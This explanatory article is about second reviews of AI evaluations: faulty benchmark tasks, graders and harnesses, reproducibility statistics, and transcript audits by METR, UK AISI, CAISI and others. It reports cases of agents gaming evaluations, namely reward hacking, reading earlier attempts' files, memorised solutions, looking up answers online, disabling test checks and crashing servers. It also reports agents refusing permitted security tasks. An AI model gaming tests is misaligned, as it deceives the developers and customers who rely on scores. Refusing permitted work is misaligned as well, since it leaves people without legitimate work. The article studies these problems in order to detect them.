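# Independent review of AI evaluations: checking the records, the scores and the patterns across dimensions

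## What a second review of an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks or scenarios given to an AI system, with a rule for scoring what the system does. Developers use the scores when deciding whether to release a model, and customers use them when choosing one. In a second review, someone who did not produce the result reads the records, checks the scores and considers whether they make sense together. This second evaluator may be a person, an organisation or another AI model.

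A second review is needed because people tend to be lenient with their own work and because they make ordinary errors. Because of this leniency, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), although it also found developers' internal testing more mature than outside testing at the time. To catch errors, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a company rule that staff do not take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details and read some of the records.

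Other fields have done this for longer. In content analysis, a social science method for sorting texts into categories, two people code the same sample separately and the researchers report how often the two agree. Many clinical trials have an outcome committee of specialists who do not know which treatment each patient received. When a hospital reports a heart attack, the committee decides from the patient's medical file whether the event meets the trial's definition. Computer science conferences added artifact review, in which reviewers obtain a paper's code and data and try to run them. AI evaluation borrows from all of these, sometimes openly. For example, *EEFA* (2026), a proposed framework for the ethical evaluation of AI agents, takes its target for agreement between raters from content analysis.

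### From one task to a published claim

τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra, measures how well agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) serve an airline's customers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the test's 50 tasks and the results of 13 agents, so a reader can follow a task from the instruction to the claim and see where errors enter.

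A second review checks the tasks themselves for faults. In the evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues examined, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to cancel a reservation. The agent being tested has a policy document and access to a database, and an answer key lists the correct actions. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the key contradicted the policy, for instance by expecting a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions (one never specified which reservation to cancel), and eight had database or grading errors. Anthropic reports a similar fault in tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The instructions told models to reach a certain score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost credit.

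**The scaffold** is the set of prompts, tools and loops wrapped around the model so that it can act. A missing tool lowers the score in a way that looks like a lack of ability. According to Kirgis and colleagues, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing software packages. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for this layer, while many evaluators use that word only for the next layer.

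The **harness** is the software that runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. Each attempt should start from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining files that recorded earlier attempts.

The transcript shows what the agent wrote and did, step by step. It is part of the log, the full record of the run, which also holds the instructions, settings, final output and grading. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a reviewer has to compare the transcript with the database to notice. Logs can also be incomplete. An agent may receive instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, and a reviewer who is missing some of these instructions may be unable to tell whether a shortcut broke a rule.

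The grader may be a program, a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that applies a rubric. A rubric is a written procedure for deciding which score or label a transcript gets. In two of the airline tasks, the grading program marked correct actions as wrong because it mishandled data types.

τ-Bench results are usually reported as pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts. For a task with *n* attempts and *c* successes, Kirgis and colleagues estimate pass^5 as C(*c*,5)/C(*n*,5), the share of possible groups of five attempts that contain only successes. Six successes in eight attempts give 6/56, or about 11%. The similarly named pass@5 is the share of groups with at least one success, which is 100% for the same agent, so a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the agent.

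Across the 13 agents, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Agents therefore averaged under 2% on the flawed tasks, which roughly halved the overall average. The true figure could be lower than 40%, however, because the team's search was much less likely to find tasks that gave credit wrongly than tasks that withheld earned credit. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the rubric for the team's LLM judges set successful runs aside.

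**The claim.** A reader may conclude from a high score that the agent is fit to serve customers. Real customers press for exceptions, and in 13 of the sound tasks the simulated customer was told to do the same. An LLM judge counted how often each agent gave way and broke the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give way. Resistance to persuasion is a separate dimension, which means it is scored apart from other qualities such as task success. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but a gap of that size matters to anyone choosing between the two agents.

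Second evaluators can disagree about which tasks are faulty, as they did on the airline tasks. A team at Amazon had already examined the same 50 tasks by hand. It agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41, with 20 flagged by both teams and 21 by neither. Of the other nine, Kirgis and colleagues alone flagged five and Amazon alone flagged four. Two LLM judges flagged more tasks than either team did, with 35 flagged by GPT-5 and 33 by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

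One way to deal with such differences is a review panel, in which several second evaluators judge separately and then settle their disagreements by a stated procedure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a majority vote and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds. Adjudication is the step that resolves a disagreement and records the reason. Kirgis and colleagues listed their differences with Amazon and kept their own labels as the reference, so the figure of 25 flawed tasks is still one team's judgement.

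### The three tasks of a review

**Verifying the documentation** means checking whether the records are complete and whether the run they describe produced the reported number. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for agents that repeat published machine-learning experiments. An auditor, usually OpenAI's coding agent Codex, traces each reported value to the file that contains it, the record of the run and the script that generated it. The auditor also checks timestamps to see whether the run came before the result, and compares digital fingerprints of the files with the recorded versions. A "Finder" then proposes violations, a "Refuter" tries to overturn them, and a panel considers any still in dispute.

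The agents in this study could see the published score they were supposed to reproduce, so an agent could match it perfectly by copying it into its submission. Checking the arithmetic or comparing the score with the others would not reveal the copying. Reviewers could detect it only by checking whether the records show a run that produced the score.

**Confirming the scores** means checking whether the grading rule gives the same score when reapplied to the same logs, and whether the agent's actions deserve that score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found, among other problems, that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Both changes were made together, so the 53-point difference cannot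 be attributed to grading alone. Kirgis and colleagues attribute a 17% underestimate to overly strict numerical limits.

Scores can also be too high. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model gains credit through an unintended shortcut. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. A complete and authentic log can still contain wrong grades like these, so a reviewer has to regrade the transcripts to find them.

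**Assessing patterns across dimensions** means checking whether the separate scores support the same account of the system. Dubois and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of the 40 exercises in Cybench, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The results of these 400 attempts were unexpectedly poor. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

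Each of those failing grades was correct, since the agent had not submitted the string, and the logs were in order. The mistake was inferring a lack of skill from a low score. To catch it, a reviewer has to compare refusals with success rates. A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few cases, because models refuse in many different ways. The team therefore wrote a rubric for an LLM judge, with four categories ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. Distinguishing refusal from inability matters because a model that refuses to attack a system may still be able to, and someone who gets past the refusal can use that ability.

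The order of the three tasks matters because a reviewer cannot regrade a transcript that the harness did not keep, and a comparison between dimensions is of little use if one of the scores comes from a faulty grader.

### Who carries out the review

The simplest second review uses a colleague as a second rater. *EEFA* calls for two trained raters to score six of twelve benchmarks separately and resolve disagreements through discussion, with a target of 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. This protocol is still a proposal, and many studies have no second rater. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026), one reviewer did all the coding for a comparison of ten evaluation protocols, and nobody recoded them independently. Dubois and colleagues also had a single researcher label the transcripts they used to test their refusal judge, on the grounds that refusal is relatively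 objective. Using one rater is defensible for plain refusals, but less so when an agent drifts away from the task without explanation.

**A standing panel** is a fixed body that reviews results or methods as they arise. Formal panels are rare in AI evaluation, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has one. Its independent academic panel reviews the testing methodology, including how ARC Prize scores systems and protects its hidden test data. The foundation itself certifies individual scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions a panel of biology experts whom the company invited to try out particular models and rate their usefulness. These experts produced new evidence rather than reviewing someone else's.

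Second raters and outside organisations therefore do most of the reviewing in practice. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. These organisations do two quite different kinds of work.

An outside organisation may review a developer's report. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls this confirmation, which includes re-running selected tests, reviewing the methods and examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. OpenAI used a methods review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. The company had retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, an expensive experiment that few outsiders could repeat. Over several weeks, the reviewers received evaluation records and details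 of the method, and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for declining others, so it had the final say in disagreements about its own work. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that a review that only examines documents cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

**An outside organisation may instead run its own tests**, using methods it chooses. For GPT-5, these included METR's time-horizon measurement and a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio. The developer decides how much access and time the testers get, and SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's later model Astra. Independent tests can show that a safety conclusion fails under a different method, which a review of the developer's report may never reveal. They also produce a new result, with its own tasks, scaffold and grader, which needs a second evaluator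 as much as the original did. If the two results differ, the difference alone does not show where the mistake is, so someone still has to read both sets of logs.

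## What it means for an evaluation result to be reproducible

A result is reproducible when someone can check it again and get the same answer. In AI evaluation this can mean several things, because a second evaluator may repeat only the last step or may start again from nothing. Suppose a company reports that its agent solved 62% of 200 tasks. A second evaluator could:

- re-score the result, by grading the saved logs again under the same rule
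- re-analyse it, by keeping the grades and redoing the statistics, with the same method or a different one
- re-run the evaluation, by giving the agent the same tasks again with the same scaffold, harness and settings
- rebuild the evaluation, by writing new tasks and a new grader from the published description.

Other fields have their own words for these checks, and the definitions conflict. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the scheme of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines three terms. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result using the authors' own artifacts, such as code and data, and replicability means that it can do so using artifacts it developed itself. ACM swapped the last two terms in 2020 to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020),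 so older computer science papers may use them the other way round.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) distinguishes the two terms by whether the data are new. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods. Replicability means getting consistent results from a new study that collects its own data, even if the same laboratory runs both studies.

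The two schemes can give a re-run different names. If an outside team runs the company's agent on the same tasks with the company's software, ACM calls it reproducibility. The National Academies' term depends on what counts as data. The tasks are the same, but evaluators grade the transcripts, which are new, so under that scheme the re-run is probably best described as a replication. The National Academies also expect a reproduction to match almost bit for bit in many cases, and an agent rarely behaves identically in two runs.

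| Check | What stays the same | What is new | ACM term (outside team) | National Academies term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Logs and grading rule | Grades | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Re-analysing | Grades | Calculation | Reproducibility if the method is unchanged, otherwise no clear term | Reproducibility if the method is unchanged, otherwise no clear term |
| Re-running | Model, tasks and software | Transcripts and grades | Reproducibility | Replicability, if transcripts count as data |
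| Rebuilding | Model and research question | Tasks, grader, transcripts and grades | Replicability | Replicability |

### What success or failure shows

Re-scoring the same logs with a grading program should give identical grades. If it does not, someone has probably changed the grader, altered the logs or made a copying mistake. (Human raters and LLM judges disagree to some extent even when nothing has gone wrong.) A match shows that the reported number follows from the logs and the grading rule, but not whether the agent would do as well a second time.

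A successful re-run shows that the first score was not due to chance and that the evaluator documented the setup well enough for someone to reuse it. A failed re-run may be due to chance, a missing setting, a change in the model or another cause.

Rebuilding the evaluation is the most demanding check. A team that writes its own tasks and grader does not inherit the original's faults, so agreement is strong evidence for the result. Disagreement is hard to interpret because so much has changed at once, and the new tasks may be harder. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* points out that a benchmark is one sample from all the problems it could have contained. Another sample would rank models somewhat differently.

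METR's time-horizon measurements include a partial case. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured models again. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks the set contained. Because the same team made the extension, this is weaker evidence than a rebuild by outsiders would be.

### Re-analysing the same data

A published figure can change a good deal without anyone running a model again. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the statistics behind the time horizon. METR gives each model several attempts at each task and then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

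probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. It also affects the 80% time horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is three hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5.

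Until 3 March 2026, METR's code mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve at that end. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the horizon comes out too long. Correcting the mistake left the transcripts and grades unchanged but cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

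Even with the mistake corrected, the results depend on choices that statisticians could reasonably disagree about. Other plausible curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record had improved. Failures on easy tasks force the curve to be shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate more, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

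Most of these alternatives fell within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The re-analysis therefore does not overturn METR's findings, but it is a good reason to quote the interval along with the estimate.

METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can do this kind of work too. The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted different statistical models to the public data, and a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with its approach to the 80% horizon. But outsiders cannot re-run the whole evaluation, because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

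### When a re-run differs by more than chance

Suppose the second evaluator re-runs the company's evaluation and the agent scores 56% instead of 62%. Some difference is normal, so the evaluator has to compare the gap with the amount of variation that chance would produce. For two independent samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

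where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tasks. With 200 tasks each time, this is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.56 × 0.44/200), or about 4.9 percentage points. The gap of six points is about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time, so the lower score is no evidence that the first result was wrong.

The second result does little to confirm the first either, because the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −4 to 16 points, so a serious decline remains possible. With 2,000 tasks in each run, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points, and the same drop would be about 3.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a drop that large roughly once in 9,000 tries, so the evaluator should look for another cause.

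This formula suits a rebuild, where the second evaluator draws new tasks. A re-run uses the same tasks, and the formula then usually overstates the role of chance. Part of the variation it allows for comes from one sample of tasks being harder than the other, which cannot happen when the tasks are identical. What matters is how many tasks changed outcome. If *b* tasks went from pass to fail and *c* went from fail to pass, the standard error is

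SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

The number of tasks whose outcome changes between runs may be quite small. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if the agent had a 50% chance of success on every mixed task, only about a sixth of all the tasks would change outcome between two runs, or about 33 out of 200.

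Suppose that 23 tasks went from pass to fail and 11 went from fail to pass. The score still drops by six points, but the standard error is now 2.9 points, so the drop is 2.1 standard errors. By the usual threshold of about two, this is evidence of a real change. The evaluator could not have known this from the two totals, which is a good reason to publish the result for each task.

More attempts at each task also help, but they are not a substitute for more tasks. Six attempts at each of 200 tasks produce 1,200 results, but an agent that always fails a particular task adds the same result six times. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by resampling groups of related tasks first, then individual tasks, and then attempts.

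A statistically clear difference may still be too small to matter. In its original badge rules, ACM asked for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment and said that differences should not change a paper's main claims. A re-run score of 56% would support the company's claim if it said that its agent solves more than half of the tasks, but not if it said that the agent beats a competitor that scores 60%.

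### One model under two harnesses

These calculations assume that the setup stayed the same. When the setup changes, scores can differ widely, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores come from different harnesses, a word ARC Prize uses for the scaffold as well. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort. With effort at the maximum for both, the scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in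 the Provider Adapter harness, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

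ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

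A second evaluator who used the Provider Adapter without realising the original score came from the Standard harness could mistakenly conclude that the original score was wrong. ARC Prize now labels each score with its harness. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes published guidance that also covers this problem, in which an international network of government AI institutes tells evaluators to attend to both the settings used to generate outputs and the criteria used to score them.

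### Scores that are reproducible and wrong

Suppose an agent answers 140 of the 200 questions on a mathematics test correctly, but a bug in the grading program rejects 16 of those answers because they are written as fractions. The agent scores 124 out of 200, or 62%, when it should have scored 70%. Re-scoring the logs with the same program gives exactly 62% again. Re-running the test gives a score close to 62%, and running it a hundred times makes the wrong score look more certain.

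The test in this example has high reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. It has lower validity, which is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to. The Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A rebuild could expose the bug if the new team did not reuse the old grader. Otherwise, someone would have to read the rejected answers to find it.

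Something very similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare coding models. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in a real open-source project. The model receives the description and the code, and hidden tests check its solution. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still reported serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. At least six engineers examined each audited problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

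The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. A capable model may keep failing a problem because its test is broken, so these were sensible problems to audit, but faults are likely to be more common among them than in the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, and it did not cover the other 362.

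The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name that the description did not mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. A further 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not specify.

OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. All the leading models it tested could recall parts of some problems or their published solutions, which means the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. This error is just as repeatable, because a model that has memorised a solution can produce it again in the next run.

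OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, disputed that recommendation based on an audit of 100 of the test's tasks. One task required a function that should return "true" when a value is absent from a list. The original programmers had written the function incorrectly, and the benchmark had copied their incorrect tests, so a model that wrote it correctly would fail every time.

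OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither the agents nor the engineers examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit could not find faults that the filter missed.

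The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a model can guess what a vague task description intended, but others are not, because some tests accept incomplete solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because it found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

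### Models that have changed or been retired

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. If the developer updates or withdraws the model, a second evaluator can no longer re-run the original evaluation or test the old model on a rebuilt one.

An update can be harder to deal with than a withdrawal, because the evaluator may not know about it. If a re-run gives a much lower score, the first result may have been wrong or the model may have become worse, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the new score alone. Recording the exact model version and the date of each run can help narrow this down. ACM's original rules allowed authors to leave out proprietary artifacts if they documented them and explained how to obtain them. Such instructions do not help once nobody outside the company can obtain the old version. Only the developer could then repeat the run, and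 only if it had kept that version.

Re-scoring and re-analysis remain possible if someone has kept the logs. In its March 2026 work, METR recalculated the horizons of models as old as the original GPT-4 from stored results, and could have done so even if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4. Being able to recalculate old scores matters because estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on them as well as on new ones. Logs with several attempts at each task also show how much the agent's results varied at the time, which partly makes up for not being able to run it again.

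A reviewer cannot tell from the logs what the model would have done under other conditions. If GPT-6 Astra were no longer available and only the transcripts from the Standard harness survived, a reviewer could confirm the score of 62.7% but could not discover that the same model could reach 98.6%. The logs may also have gaps. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves between moves, so even its complete records would leave out part of how Astra reached its higher score.

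## Verifying the documentation

The review begins with the log, which Kirgis and colleagues divide into inputs, execution and outputs.

The inputs are everything the agent had before it acted. They include the task instructions, the prompts and tools in the scaffold, and any system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the task). The execution is a loop in which the model writes a message, often after some private reasoning, and usually calls a tool such as a command line or a web search. The result goes back to the model, and the loop continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

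The outputs are the final submission and its grading. The log should record what the grader received, which rubric it applied and its decision. A reviewer who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the grader misjudged a good answer or received an incomplete one.

### Testing a log for gaps

Counting the transcripts is the easiest check. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each. A complete set has 9 × 71 × 10 = 6,390 transcripts, and UK AISI had all of them.

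Missing transcripts can bias a score. Suppose a company made five attempts at each of 200 tasks, but the reviewer finds 940 transcripts instead of 1,000. The 940 transcripts contain 583 successes, or 62%. The true score could be anywhere from 58.3%, if all the missing attempts failed, to 64.3%, if they all succeeded. It is more likely to be below 62% if the harness crashed during long attempts, because long attempts tend to be failures. In UK AISI's data, transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successes.

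A reviewer can also look for gaps in each transcript. Every tool call should have a result, and every attempt should end with a submission, a reached limit or a recorded error. UK AISI looked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or broken grading, and found none.

A log may also record a setting that had little effect. UK AISI set reasoning effort to "high" for all the reasoning models it tested, but two of them used very few tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning. A reviewer who read only the configuration file would have assumed these models reasoned at length.

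### A checklist for the reviewer

| Item | What to look for | What a reviewer cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Version name, date of the run, company that hosted the model | Whether a re-run tests the same model |
| Prompts | System prompt, task instructions, automatic messages from the scaffold | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed a misleading instruction |
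| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), reasoning effort | Whether different settings explain a different score |
| Token and time limits | Limits for each answer and each attempt | Whether the agent was unable to do the task or ran out of budget |
| Tools | Installed software, internet access | Whether the agent lacked something it needed, or could look up the answer |
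| Number of runs | Attempts at each task and how the evaluator combined them | How uncertain the score is, and whether it is an average or a best result |
| Excluded runs | A list with reasons, including settings that the evaluator tried and dropped | Whether the evaluator left out bad results |
| Grader version | Version of the grading code, or the LLM judge's model, prompt and logs | Whether re-scoring applies the same rule |

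Omissions like these have already caused confusion. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different harnesses.

Internet access caused a similar problem for CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline, and the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preference. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the center discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that others had posted.

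Token limits affect how a failure should be interpreted. UK AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents' results on cybersecurity tasks kept improving up to 50 million tokens, so an agent that fails at 2.5 million might succeed with a higher limit.

Excluded runs are the hardest item to check, because the remaining logs may contain no trace of them. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on a 200-task test and reports the best score. If about a sixth of the tasks change outcome between any two runs, each score has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The best of ten will then be about three points too high on average, and a reviewer could detect this only from a record of the other nine runs.

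### How often published results lack these details

Most published results omit even basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, taken from Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results from papers, leaderboards and harness logs, converted into one format. Each record lists who ran the evaluation and with what settings, and marks any unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default.

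The study's main percentages count different things, so they are easy to misquote.

The team sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 48,698 of them (96.5%) were missing at least one basic setting. For most tests, the only basic settings were the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent tests, the team also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits, and the plan and limits were always missing.

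This check is easy to pass, since a record can omit both the random seed and the hardware. An evaluation may still be repeatable if its record fails, because some records come from leaderboards and a setting that the evaluator published elsewhere may count as missing. For the 180 model and benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

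The median documentation completeness across the 635 benchmarks was 10.7%. This is equivalent to three of the 28 items that the team said should accompany a benchmark, such as its goals, intended uses and known limitations. Many of these items come from descriptions that a separate tool generates automatically, and only 211 of the benchmarks had such a description. The low median therefore reflects the tool's limited coverage as well as poor documentation.

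Only one party reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 model and benchmark pairs, so readers had no second party's score to compare with the first. That party was usually not the developer. Developer-only reporting was 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones.

**Diverging scores (51.9%).** This figure covers only 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric. Scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Among all model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% diverged by that much, so the figure does not mean that half of all published scores are in dispute. The threshold also does not account for chance, and two runs of a 200-task test can easily differ by five points without any error.

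### What UK AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI used the same type of tasks as Cybench. The newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Staff then read a sample of failed attempts, measured the length and tool use of all the transcripts, and used keyword searches and an LLM judge to look for particular behaviour.

Transcript lengths revealed a serious fault. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which UK AISI calls B4, ran to around 800 messages. In these transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." B4 usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, and it called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. Warnings about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of the transcripts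 from another model, B5.

Other models had trouble with the scaffold, which expected a tool call in every message. Models B1, B2 and B3 made one in fewer than 75% of their messages. After each message without one, the scaffold sent an instruction to continue, which used up tokens and filled the conversation with repeated prompts. On tasks that no model solved, these models also tended to give up by declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do.

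These faults show that the pass rates were unreliable measures of ability, but they do not show how far off the rates were. UK AISI did not correct the faults and rerun the tests, although it thought B4 might have scored much higher without them. The LLM judge read only a subset of the transcripts, one message at a time, and staff checked its labels informally.

### How CAISI searched for cheating

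CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models as reviewers. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the findings, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. For each benchmark, staff write a rubric of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and does not count. An "other" category covers anything unexpected.
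2. Three reviewer models receive the rubric, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution.
3. Each reviewer reports any cheating it suspects, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. The tool averages the confidence scores. CAISI's published results count cases with an average of at least 5.

Reviewer scores of 9, 6 and 2 average 5.7, so the case counts, while scores of 10, 2 and 1 average 4.3, so it does not, even though one reviewer is certain. CAISI used disagreements like this while developing the rubric, because they often pointed to an unclear rule. It also began with deliberately overzealous reviewers, since staff could discard false alarms but would never see a case the reviewers missed. The reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution, because they no longer mistook unusual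 but legitimate methods for cheating.

In 0.3% of the Cybench logs, the agent succeeded by cheating, having found the answer or a walkthrough online. CAISI identified three such cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and disabled checks to pass the tests in 0.2%.

The rate was much higher on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability. In 4.8% of logs, the agent instead succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack. These percentages are of all attempts, including failed ones, so cheating accounts for a larger share of the successes. For example, if agents succeeded in 24% of the CVE-Bench logs, a fifth of those successes would be cheating.

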